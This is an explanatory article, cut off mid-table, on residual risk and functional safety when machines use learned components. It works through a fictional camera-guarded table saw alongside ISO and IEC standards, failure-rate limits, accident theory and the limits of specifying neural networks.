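# Can functional safety be achieved with systems that learn? Residual risk and AI in machinery

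## What are residual risk and functional safety?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protective systems working correctly. A light curtain that stops a press when someone reaches in is part of functional safety, but a rounded corner on the press is not. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the machine's designer and user have taken protective measures. It includes the chance that a protective system will fail.

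Engineers developed both ideas for machines whose behaviour was specified in advance. Manufacturers now also use learned components, which are parts of a control or protective system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. One example is a neural network that finds hands in a camera image. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether such a component can perform a safety function, and about how anyone could determine the residual risk.

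Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. Their joint guide for standards writers, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines the basic terms, and ISO 12100 applies them to machines. The published edition of ISO 12100 is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). ISO (2025) circulated a draft successor that brings artificial intelligence into the scope, and a catalogue entry of the German standards institute, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists a further draft from July 2026.

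### Hazard, harm and risk

In ISO 12100, harm means physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Guide 51 also counts damage to property and the environment as harm, but ISO 12100 does not, so a ruined workpiece does not count as harm here. A hazard can be present all the time, like a turning blade, or appear unexpectedly, like a piece of wood that the blade throws back. When a person comes within reach of a hazard, ISO calls this a hazardous situation.

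Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO's 2025 draft splits the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Probability and severity need not be multiplied, and the draft acknowledges that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate. It puts reducing risk ahead of estimating it with absolute precision, and warns designers not to treat an absence of accidents as a sign of low risk. The 2010 edition assumes that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes a protective measure.

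### A saw in three steps

A table saw in a joinery serves as an example. A circular blade projects through a slot in the table, and the operator pushes the wood against it by hand. A neural network evaluates every image from a camera above the saw. When it detects a hand close to the blade, the control system cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. Manufacturers already sell saws with camera-based hand detection, but this one is fictional and all figures for it are illustrative.

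The designer first defines the limits of the machine, including who will use it, on which materials, in what light and dust, and with what foreseeable misuse. ISO's 2025 draft adds the limits of any artificial intelligence, such as the type of data used to train it. For the saw, the designer might have to record that the training images showed bare hands and three kinds of work glove. After defining these limits, the designer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them in three steps in a fixed order.

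Inherently safe design comes first. It changes the machine itself, without guards or protective devices, and is the only step that can eliminate a hazard. The options for the saw are limited because a blade that can cut oak can also cut flesh, but for many cuts a powered feeder can push the wood and keep hands away.

The next step is safeguarding. A hood covers the blade, and a riving knife behind it keeps the cut from closing and the wood from kicking back. An emergency stop complements these safeguards. The camera, the network and the brake also belong to this step because together they form a protective device.

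Information for users comes last. The manual explains how to work with the saw, which training operators need and which risks remain.

The order reflects experience of how well each kind of measure works. According to ISO's draft, features of the machine itself tend to stay effective, whereas even a well-designed safeguard can fail or people can defeat it, and users may not follow instructions. After each step, the designer also has to check whether the measure has created a new hazard. For example, a brake that stops the blade in a few milliseconds may loosen a carbide tooth, so the designer then has to assess the risk of a flying tooth as well.

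ISO distinguishes the residual risk that remains after the designer's measures from the residual risk that remains after the user has added training, supervision or push sticks. On the saw, several risks remain after the designer's measures. The blade is sharp even when it stands still, and someone has to change it. Sawdust can cover the lens, a wide board can hide a hand from the camera, and the brake wears. *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, describes the same sequence, which ends with the duty to inform users of the residual risks. Under ISO's draft, a sign that reads only "Danger" is not enough, and a warning may not replace a design measure or safeguard that the manufacturer should have applied.

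The designer may stop reducing risk once the remaining risk is tolerable, or acceptable; the draft treats the two words as synonyms. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context under the current values of society, and the draft adds legal requirements as a minimum. The definition gives no number, and how to arrive at one is a separate subject.

### What a safety function has to do

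A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping the saw blade when the camera detects a hand is a safety function, but counting the finished boards is not. A safety function can obviously fail by not acting, and Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that acting in the wrong situation can also be dangerous. A needless stop of the saw mostly wastes time. But an operator whose saw stops ten times a day for no reason has a motive to switch the camera off, and designers must take such motives into account when they estimate the risk.

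The designer has to specify what triggers the function, and how quickly and in which surroundings it must work, before anyone can grade it. Suppose the camera, network and brake together take a tenth of a second, and a hand moves at two metres per second. The hand then travels 20 centimetres before the blade stops, so the detection zone has to extend at least that far from the blade.

Functional safety covers only the risks controlled by such functions. A reliability grade for the control system does not reduce the risk from a slippery floor in front of the saw. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger et al., 2021) describes IEC 61508 as the basic standard for hardware and software, and IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 as the most important standards for machinery. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (strictest). ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL), from a to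 e (strictest).

### The risk graph

How strict the grade must be follows from the risk that the function has to reduce. ISO 13849-1 contains a small decision tree for this, the risk graph, and Wieland's *Safety Guidelines Poster* (2018), a wall chart from a supplier of safety components, sets out its parameters:

- Severity is S1 for slight, normally reversible injuries and S2 for severe ones, death included.
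- Exposure is F1 when people are near the hazard seldom or briefly, and F2 when they are there often or for long.
- Avoidance is P1 when a person can escape the harm under specific conditions, and P2 when escape is barely possible.

The tree starts at PL a for a slight injury and at PL c for a severe one. F2 and P2 each add one grade.

The 2016 edition also let designers consider how probable the hazardous event was. Wieland left this parameter off the chart, saying that the standard offered no method to justify a choice. The 2023 edition makes it part of P. Pilz's *Important functional safety standard re-drafted* (2023), a notice from another supplier, mentions five factors for judging avoidance and probability.

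The saw's blade can take off a finger, which gives S2. The operator's hands approach it at nearly every cut, all day long, which gives F2. Avoidance is harder to judge. ISO's draft lists factors for designers to consider, such as people's skill, their awareness of the risk, their reflexes and how quickly a situation turns into harm. An experienced joiner can see the blade and knows what it does, which supports P1. But when the wood jerks and drags a hand forward, contact comes too fast for any reflex, so the rating is P2 and the required level is PL e.

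An assessor who gave more weight to the joiner's skill would choose P1 and arrive at PL d, where the limit on dangerous failures is ten times higher. The parameters also have to reflect the measures the designer has already taken. If the powered feeder handles most cuts, F1 becomes defensible and the required level also drops to PL d. For some types of machine, the committees have removed this discretion by specifying the required level in the standard for that type.

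### What the grades permit

Each grade sets a limit on dangerous failures. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect someone when they need it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also counts failures that make the function less likely to operate. The limits in ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 correspond as follows.

| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Probability of dangerous failure on demand, less than |
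|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ |
| c | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹ |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

The last column applies only to SILs because ISO (2023) restricts ISO 13849-1 to safety functions in high-demand or continuous operation. A demand is an occasion on which the safety function must act, and IEC 61508 classes demand as high if it occurs more than once a year. A function that acts less often, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, must meet the limits for failure on demand. The saw's hand detection acts far more often, so it must meet the limits for failure per hour.

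The hourly figure describes how often the protective system fails in a way that leaves it unable to protect, whether or not a hand is near at the time. PL e allows at most one such failure in ten million hours. If the saw runs 2,000 hours a year, that is one failure in 5,000 years of use, or one a year among 5,000 saws. The figure was formerly called the "probability of dangerous failure per hour". The German accident insurers' association DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 uses the term "average frequency" instead, with no technical change. The new name is more accurate because the figure is a rate.

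Every part of the chain shares the same allowance for dangerous failures. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens example of an emergency stop with a ceiling of PL e. Detection, by the stop button, contributes 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour. Evaluation contributes 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, made up of 2 × 10⁻⁹ each from the controller and its output module and 1 × 10⁻⁹ from the input module. Detection and evaluation together use about 6 per cent of what PL e permits, and the failure rate of the contactors that cut the power must stay within the rest. The saw's camera, the computer that runs the network and the brake would have to share the allowance in the same way.

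Besides the rate, a grade requires designers to show a suitable architecture (often two channels, so that one can fail), enough diagnostic coverage (the fraction of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself), and resistance to single causes that disable both channels at once.

Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a function fails when it has to act. For a function that seldom acts, engineers estimate it by multiplying the rate of undetected dangerous failures by half the interval between tests, because a hidden failure goes undiscovered for half that interval on average. With 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and a test once a year (8,760 hours), the result is about 2 × 10⁻³. The component is in the SIL 2 band by both its hourly failure rate and its probability of failure on demand.

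The distinction matters for the saw because developers test a network on images and learn what share of hands it misses. That share resembles a probability on demand, so to compare it with a limit per hour, they also need to know how often a hand gets too close. If that happens once every ten working hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour would allow one miss in a million approaches. If it happens ten times an hour, the same limit would allow only one in a hundred million. Even then, the comparison is questionable because the limits in the table are for a different kind of failure.

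### Random and systematic failures

Some failures are random, such as a relay contact welding shut or a capacitor drying out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail this way, but a manufacturer who tests enough parts can estimate the failure rate. Engineers keep this rate low by using good components and limit the consequences by adding a second channel, which will probably still work when the first has broken.

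A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the specification, the design or the software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a programmer has entered the blade's stopping time wrongly, so that the saw releases its brake too early when the blade is large. Every saw with that software will do so with every large blade, whether the saw is new or old. A second channel with the same program does not help. To guard against this, designers use channels that differ in design or technology, and hope that they do not share the same mistake.

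The older vocabulary hardly covered such cases. ISO's 2010 edition defines failure as the termination of an ability to perform a required function, and adds that this does not apply to items consisting of software only. Software does not wear out, so it cannot lose an ability in this way; any ability it lacks was missing from the start. ISO's 2025 draft drops that remark and also traces faults to deficiencies in specification and design.

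Engineers count random failures and compare the result with the table, but they reduce systematic failures through disciplined development: written requirements, reviews, restrictions on how programmers may write code, tests by people who did not write the code, and control of every later change. A higher SIL requires more of these measures, which IEC 61508 lists in tables for each stage of the work. Adler and Klaes stress that the numerical targets concern only random hardware faults and that every software fault counts as systematic. A SIL 3 claim therefore consists of a number for the hardware and a record of the development measures applied to the software.

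No standard states how many software faults that work must prevent. Adler and Klaes see this as a difficulty for learned components, because any new tables of measures for training and data would naturally be expected to be as effective as the existing ones at the same SIL, and nobody has measured how effective those are. The existing tables give little guidance on learned components. Becker and colleagues found an entry on artificial intelligence for fault correction, which is neither recommended nor advised against at SIL 1.

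### A component that comes from training

KAN describes machine learning as computers learning a task from data, without explicit programming. A neural network is, roughly, a long calculation that takes the brightness values of an image, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and ends with a single number, such as a score between 0 and 1 for "hand near the blade". The multipliers, often millions of them, are the network's parameters. They start out random, so the scores are meaningless at first. The developers collect images of the saw table and label each one as showing a hand or not. A training program then feeds a batch of images through the network and computes an error from the gap between scores and labels. For each parameter, it calculates whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the error, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers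 it. After many thousands of rounds, the scores mostly agree with the labels, and the developers check the network on images not used in training. They also choose a threshold score above which the blade stops. With a threshold of 0.3, the saw will miss fewer hands than with 0.7, but it will stop more often when no hand is near.

The finished network contains no rule for what a hand looks like. A reviewer can find a wrong stopping time in a conventional program by reading it line by line, but can't check a network's millions of multipliers that way. KAN further objects that designers of such systems have been unable to explain satisfactorily, even after the event, why a system behaved as it did.

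A learned component is frozen if its parameters no longer change once it is in use. The network in the example saw is frozen, so the same image always produces the same score. This makes its errors systematic in the strict sense. If it misjudges an image once, it will misjudge that image every time, on every saw with that version. But no two camera images are quite alike, so in the workshop the misses look scattered, almost like random failures, and it is tempting to describe them with a rate.

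With continuing learning, new data change the parameters while the machine is in use. Such a saw might collect images in its own workshop, adapt to the light there and to the operator's gloves, and could well improve. But after the first adjustment, the version that the testers examined no longer controls the brake, and two saws of the same model begin to differ. ISO's 2025 draft lists unintended self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence among the reasons why a machine may malfunction, alongside software errors and power disturbances. Its example is a rate of false negatives, here overlooked hands, that exceeds an acceptable limit.

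Developers can still update a frozen network by retraining it in the laboratory, testing the result and installing it on saws already sold. This replaces one frozen component with another. The draft requires validation of any remote software update that can affect safety, and with this kind of update there is at least a fixed version to validate.

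## Why is no machine absolutely safe?

A designer could carry out all three steps without a mistake, and the saw would still pose some risk. Most of the reasons are practical and concern what engineers can build and what people will pay for or put up with. These reasons matter more for some machines than for others, but there is also a logical reason that applies to every machine.

### A blade has to cut

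On many machines, the hazard is part of the function. A joinery's saw, for example, needs a sharp edge to cut. In other fields, engineers can sometimes remove a hazard altogether. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of replacing flammable materials with fireproof ones, which engineers prefer to keeping the flammable ones cool.

This reason is weaker than it seems, though, because cutting requires only the wood, not the hand, to be at the blade. A fully enclosed saw with an automatic feed can cut boards with nobody near the blade. But the joiner can then no longer guide an odd-shaped piece by eye, so the exposure at a table saw comes as much from how people want to work as from the blade. Even with an enclosed saw, someone has to open the enclosure to change the blade.

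### Parts fail, sometimes together

Any part that must act to protect someone has some chance of failing to act. Extra channels lower that chance but never bring it to zero. Suppose the camera system misses a hand in one approach in a thousand, and an independent second sensor does the same. Both would then miss in one approach in a million. A third such sensor would lower that to one in a billion.

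Multiplying the probabilities only works if the failures are independent. Sawdust that covers the camera lens may cover the second sensor too. If dust causes a tenth of the camera's misses and always blinds both devices, the pair misses at least one approach in ten thousand, a hundred times the calculated rate.

Designers can make some failures harmless. Hansson mentions the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver falls asleep. Similarly, a spring-loaded brake that needs current to stay open will close when the power fails. But the spring doesn't protect against a worn brake lining.

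People also remove protection, or rely on it too much. A joiner may have to take off the hood to cut a groove, and may not put it back. Hansson cites research on drivers who drove faster or braked later in cars with better brakes. An operator who trusts the camera might let a hand get closer to the blade. Hansson believes nobody can put a meaningful probability on how people will react to a new and untested design.

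### Misuse and cost

Hansson uses bridges to ask how far a designer's responsibility extends. If a bridge collapses, people blame the engineers. But people also climb the arches, dive into the river and throw things at passing boats, and bridge designers have not traditionally been held responsible for most of that. Makers of machines have a wider duty. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, explain that European manufacturers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as sawing without the guide fence. Even a conscientious designer, however, cannot guard against misuse that nobody foresaw.

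Engineers could reduce almost any single risk further if someone paid for it. The sociologist Downer (2010) remarks in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that they could design a near-perfect safety valve for ten million dollars, but could not treat every component that way. Sometimes reducing a risk also makes the machine less useful. If the saw's designer extended the detection zone from 20 to 60 centimetres, the saw would stop whenever someone guided a short board.

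When people stop reducing a machine's risk because of cost, they could still reduce it further. A manufacturer who cites cost should therefore state what the next measure would cost and how much risk it would remove.

### No evidence rules out the next accident

Even if a designer overcame all these obstacles, nobody could know it, because no procedure proves that the designer's list of hazards is complete. An engineer can prove completeness only within a model. For example, two relays that can each either work or weld shut have four combinations, and an engineer can check all four. But the check does not cover a relay of the wrong type fitted during a repair, because the model does not include that case.

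Experience cannot prove that a machine is absolutely safe either. A thousand saws could run for ten years without injuring anyone, and one could still injure someone tomorrow. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. It applies to a wooden spoon as much as to a saw, so it is no help in judging how large a risk is or in choosing between two machines.

Downer uses an aircraft accident to show how the limits of evidence matter in engineering. On 28 April 1988, an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, between two Hawaiian islands. The pilots landed the plane, but one flight attendant died and 65 people were injured. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with reinforcing "tear straps" between them. The straps were supposed to redirect a crack so that the skin opened in a small flap and released the pressure safely. Engineers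 expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, and the design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches.

Boeing's engineers had tested this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, and found no major cracks. But that section was new and properly bonded, and it stood in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and salt water had seeped into badly bonded joints. Tiny cracks at neighbouring rivets suddenly joined into one long crack, and the tear straps did not stop it.

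Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technological assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to believe it. He considers such accidents unavoidable as a class, because engineers have to rely on theories and tests, and every test leaves something out. He expects more of them in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to draw on, and he expects them to recur until someone finds the cause. In 1954, metal fatigue destroyed two Comet airliners within four months. The first wreck lay in the sea, and investigators worked out the cause only after the second crash. In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessment of a complex technology can contain undetectable errors.

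Downer's category has a weakness, because someone has to judge after the accident what it was reasonable to believe before it. The American investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, and a critic could add that salt air in Hawaii was predictable. Downer answers that nobody could test every combination of age, climate and manufacturing flaw. That is true, but it does not excuse every omission. Although some accidents of this kind will happen, any particular one may still result from poor work.

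### Perrow's normal accidents

Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, had given a different reason why some accidents are unavoidable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in certain systems small faults will eventually combine into a disaster, however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their many parts affect one another in unfamiliar ways that are hard to see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that effects spread quickly and automatically and leave people little time to intervene. A nuclear power plant is one example. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because one department can fail without disrupting the others, and an assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

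Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In Downer's retelling, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. A relief valve then malfunctioned, but another light wrongly indicated that it had worked. Before the accident, nothing distinguished these faults from the countless others that cause no accident, so nobody could have picked them out as warnings. On this view, the only certain defence is not to build such systems.

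Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, replies that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are too poorly defined to determine which ones. Perrow conceded part of this. By "normal" he meant inevitable, not common, and he did not count Chernobyl or Bhopal as normal accidents. Researchers around the University of California at Berkeley studied organisations that work reliably under demanding conditions, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their findings suggest that good organisation can achieve a lot, but they do not refute Perrow, because a long run without a disaster does not rule out a later one. The same fact makes his claim of inevitability very hard to test.

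Perrow's theory fits the saw poorly. The saw's protective system is tightly coupled, because it acts within a tenth of a second, but its camera, network and brake form a short, simple chain. The theory is more relevant to a factory in which dozens of machines exchange signals. Downer's argument does apply to the saw, because a single false belief, such as the belief that the training images resemble the workshop, is enough to cause an accident.

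### Safety as an acceptable amount of risk

IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, because no machine is free of all risk and the word would be useless in a standard if it required that. The International Civil Aviation Organization uses a similar definition, quoted on a slide by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency: safety is a state in which risks are under control at an acceptable level. Calling the saw safe is therefore partly a judgement about which risks people should accept.

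The definition does not quite match ordinary language. A firefighter who enters a burning house to rescue a child takes a risk that most people find acceptable, but nobody would call the rescue safe. People accept risks because of the benefits, but the benefits do not reduce the danger.

The Swedish slide also describes safety as the opposite of risk, so that less of one means more of the other. The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson dispute this in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). They argue that if risk is probability weighted by severity, safety also depends on how certain people can be of the estimate. For example, two saws might each miss an estimated one approach in a million, with the first estimate based on years of workshop records and the second on a month in a laboratory. The estimated risk is the same, but most buyers would reasonably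 call the first saw safer. Möller had already argued in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk is an estimate. He proposed an intersubjective concept instead, based on shared judgement.

Engineering practice supports them. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load engineers expect. According to Hansson, such factors guard against higher loads than expected, weaker material, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with probabilities, although data on the extremes are scarce. They have no such probabilities for the other three, and a calculation can hardly correct accurately for the possibility that it is itself wrong. In his thesis *Safety and decision-making*, Möller concludes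 that several principles of safety engineering make full sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

Hansson's best illustration is the Titanic. Its builders divided the hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed that the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and 1,500 people died. Hansson then imagines a new ship whose calculated chance of sinking is extremely low. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, so an economist recommends leaving them out. Hansson would install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

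A defender of the simpler view can answer that the probability should include the uncertainty. Suppose a buyer is 90 per cent confident in the laboratory figure for the second saw, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the saw misses one approach in a thousand. The buyer should then expect a miss in about one approach in ten thousand (0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴). The second saw therefore has the higher risk, and safety is still the opposite of risk. But the result depends mostly on the 10 per cent, which nobody can justify. If the buyer chose 1 per cent instead, the result would be about one in 90,000. Hansson's position is also incomplete, because any calculation may be wrong, including the one for the lifeboats, and he gives no rule for when to stop adding barriers.

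### Does the imperfection of all machines excuse a learned component?

People sometimes defend learned components by pointing out that no machine is absolutely safe. Everyone accepts relays and brakes, they argue, even though relays weld shut and brakes wear out, so a neural network's occasional failure to detect a hand is no reason to reject it.

The argument is partly right, because anyone who rejects the camera only because it will someday miss a hand would also have to reject every other protective device. Mattiuzzo and colleagues come close to this mistake. They object that nobody can reliably rule out wrong decisions because training data cover only some of the possible inputs, but nobody can reliably rule them out for conventional equipment either.

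But it does not follow that the risk is low enough. Suppose the network misses one hand in ten thousand. At ten approaches an hour, PL e would allow only about one miss in a hundred million. By this rough comparison, the network is ten thousand times worse. A buyer who knows only that both the network and a PL e relay circuit are imperfect cannot see this difference.

The fact that every machine carries some risk does not mean that anyone knows how large that risk is. Mattiuzzo and colleagues raise this stronger objection with the example of driverless transport vehicles that share an area with people. Under certain conditions, they accepted a version in which machine learning improves the vehicles' routes while conventional programs adjust their speed to avoid collisions. In another version, an opaque system that keeps learning adjusts the speed as well. This need not create any new hazard,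 but they considered it incompatible with the European Machinery Directive, the law in force in 2021, because the risk could no longer be assessed with proven methods. They accepted a trained decision tree that detects faults in a die-casting plant, even though it can also make mistakes, because engineers can follow how it reaches its decisions and it does not change in use.

Nobody fully knows the risk of conventional technology either, as defenders of learned components can point out. The benefit of the development measures for software has not been measured, and Boeing's engineers were wrong about aluminium after decades of experience with it. Conventional figures should therefore not be treated as certain, but some technologies are much better understood than others. According to Downer, aircraft manufacturers were slow to adopt composite materials, despite their obvious advantages, because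 they would have had to give up what decades of flights and accidents had taught them about sheet metal. A newly trained network has no such history, so its manufacturer needs other evidence that it misses hands rarely enough.

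## What does residual risk mean when behaviour is not fully specified?

Showing that the saw's network misses hands rarely enough requires first defining what counts as a hand and what counts as a miss. A relay's data sheet gives the equivalent definition in one line, but no complete definition exists for the camera. This affects both what residual risk means and how large it is.

### A failure is a departure from a requirement

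IEC 61508 counts the loss of a required function, or operation in any way other than as required, as a failure, so there can be no failure without a requirement. If a relay must open within 20 milliseconds and takes 50, any two engineers who measure it will agree that it has failed. A failure can also be called dangerous only in relation to what the safety function has to do.

Suppose the saw's specification reads "stop the blade when a hand comes within 20 centimetres". One operator wears a padded glove unlike any in the training images. Another pushes the board so that only two fingertips show behind it. Others have tattooed hands, pale patches from a skin condition, or wet fingers coated in sawdust. A colleague reaches in from the far side to catch the offcut, so the image contains three hands, one of them upside down. If the blade keeps turning in one of these cases, the specification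 doesn't make clear whether the network has failed or the case lies outside its task.

The manufacturer could resolve the ambiguity by narrowing the specification, for example to "a bare hand in full view". Failing to detect a gloved hand would then no longer count as a dangerous failure. The failure rate would fall without any change to the saw, and the operator would still lose the finger. A failure rate is therefore of little use without a description of the cases it covers.

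The saw as a whole has a clear specification, "No finger may touch a turning blade", which any accident investigator could apply. But the network receives images, and to specify its behaviour, its developers would need a rule that gives the right answer for every possible image. They trained a network because nobody can write that rule.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the same problem with pedestrians instead of hands. They examined ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508. The standard assumes that developers specify a component's safety requirements completely, refine them step by step and check each step against the one before. But rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and people also need examples to understand them.

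Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of the standard's recommended methods would still work without a specification or without a readable implementation, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods remain but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply. They did not score components that lack both a specification and a readable implementation, as most neural networks for perception do.

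The training images do not make up for the incomplete specification, because they are a limited set that may not be representative, whereas a rule applies to an unlimited number of images, including those nobody has taken yet. Salay and Czarnecki add that a network can learn incidental details of its training set. For example, if all the pictures of hands near the blade came from one workbench, the network's score may depend partly on the workbench. They also note that dangerous cases tend to be rare in the training set because they are rare in life.

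### The gap between intention and specification

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification requires. The paper traces this gap to three causes: an environment too complex and changeable to describe, a system that is complex and unpredictable, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

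Their main example is a car in city traffic, and the saw is an easier case on all three counts. Its camera looks at one table from one position. Its network is frozen, so it does not change through use. The system takes over only one decision, whether to stop, and stopping is nearly always safe, whereas a car in the fast lane cannot simply stop. Some gap still remains. DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) gives systems that detect people as an example of what developers cannot fully specify, because people look so different from one another.

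Burton and colleagues also explain that machine learning postpones the difficulty of specifying behaviour rather than removing it. Developers no longer have to write down what a pedestrian looks like, but they have to show at the end of the project, when mistakes cost more to fix, that the trained network does what they intended.

### Partial specifications

An incomplete specification can still be useful. Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing down the strongest specification available and leaving only the rest to training. For a yes-or-no decision, the specification can contain sufficient conditions, which guarantee a yes, and necessary conditions, without which the answer must be no. In their example, being an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected, is sufficient to count as a pedestrian, but it is not necessary, because a person in a wheelchair is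 a pedestrian too. Being under eight feet tall is a necessary condition. They acknowledge that even these conditions hold only with high likelihood.

For the saw, a bare hand with five visible fingers could be a sufficient condition. But a program checking this condition would have to recognise fingers, and "finger" is no easier to define than "hand". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing shapes in a form closer to the image, such as a jointed wire-frame figure, although such a model still needs some training from examples.

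Invariants avoid much of this difficulty. An invariant is a change to the input that must leave the output the same. If F(I) is the network's decision on image I and g is the change, then F(g(I)) must equal F(I) for every image. For the saw, g could darken the image slightly, because a hand in weaker light is still a hand. Developers can darken a million images by computer and look for changed decisions without labelling any of the images. Not every invariant carries over from one task to another. A pedestrian detector should give the same answer wherever in the picture the person stands, but the saw's answer has to change as the hand moves towards the blade.

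A partial specification can also help during operation. At two metres per second, a hand moves two centimetres in a hundredth of a second. If the network detects a hand 15 centimetres from the blade in one image and none in the next, a hundredth of a second later, the hand cannot have left the detection zone. A simple program can stop the blade whenever a detection disappears this way. However, none of these checks catches a padded glove that the network misses at every brightness and in every image, because the network's errors are consistent.

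Developers can sometimes replace a vague requirement with a stricter one that they can fully specify. "Detect all pedestrians within ten metres" cannot be completely specified, but "detect all obstacles within ten metres" can, and it covers pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki would then require conventional programming instead of machine learning. However, a saw that stopped for every object near the blade would also stop for the wood it is meant to cut. Making an exception for wood would require the saw to recognise wood, which is again a recognition task.

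Another approach is to specify the errors instead of the object. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) proposes correcting a network's output using "perception contracts", which set bounds for perception. It deals with quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, which networks estimate less accurately in rain and fog. It also points out that YOLO and LaneNet, two networks used for such tasks, have no error specifications. Bounds suit a distance because a controller can allow for an error of half a metre. They are harder to apply to deciding whether a hand is present, because that decision is either right or wrong.

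### Where the saw's residual risk comes from

A saw can injure someone because a part has broken, but also while every part works exactly as its makers built it. The residual risk of the protective system has at least five sources:

- **Broken hardware.** The camera's sensor dies, or the brake wears out.
- **Faulty code.** A programmer mixed up centimetres and inches in the program that compares the hand's position with the detection zone.
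- **Functional insufficiency.** Low sun dazzles the camera, or the image is too coarse to show a fingertip. Nothing is defective, but the function isn't good enough for the situation.
- **Conditions missing from the data.** The camera delivers a sharp image of the padded glove, but the developers had no such gloves in the training set.
- **Conditions that change later.** The joinery installs new lamps or starts to cut a pale wood that resembles skin.

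The term functional insufficiency comes from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that ISO published in 2022. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is inadequate even though nothing has malfunctioned. The insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the technical performance. Under the standard, missing data and later changes can also lead to functional insufficiencies. They have separate entries here because they call for different remedies. For example, better optics help against the sun but not against an unfamiliar glove, and work done before the sale cannot prevent a change three years later.

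ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for unknown ones, so that few remain. For the saw, dazzling sun becomes a known hazardous scenario once an engineer thinks of it. The standard covers road vehicles, not woodworking machines, but the distinction can be used for both. The draft that Salay and Czarnecki examined dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in tests of whole vehicles, but did not set requirements for developing the software.

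The limits on dangerous failures per hour apply to broken hardware, and the development measures for software apply to faulty code. A manufacturer can meet both and still know little about the other three sources of risk. This hardly matters for a light curtain, because an object either interrupts a beam or doesn't, but those three sources may well account for most of the risk with the camera.

### Risk as a sum over situations

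The saw's residual risk can be written as a sum. For each situation s, such as "bare hand, clean lens", one multiplies the probability of the situation, the probability of a miss in that situation, and the severity of the injury, and then adds up the results:

R = Σₛ P(s) × P(miss | s) × S(s)

A designer would need to know the quantities in the formula. If every miss results in the loss of a finger, the severity is the same in every row and can be left out of the comparison. The figures below are invented, and each approach of a hand is counted in exactly one row.

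| Situation | Share of approaches | Probability of a miss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand, clean lens | 0.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
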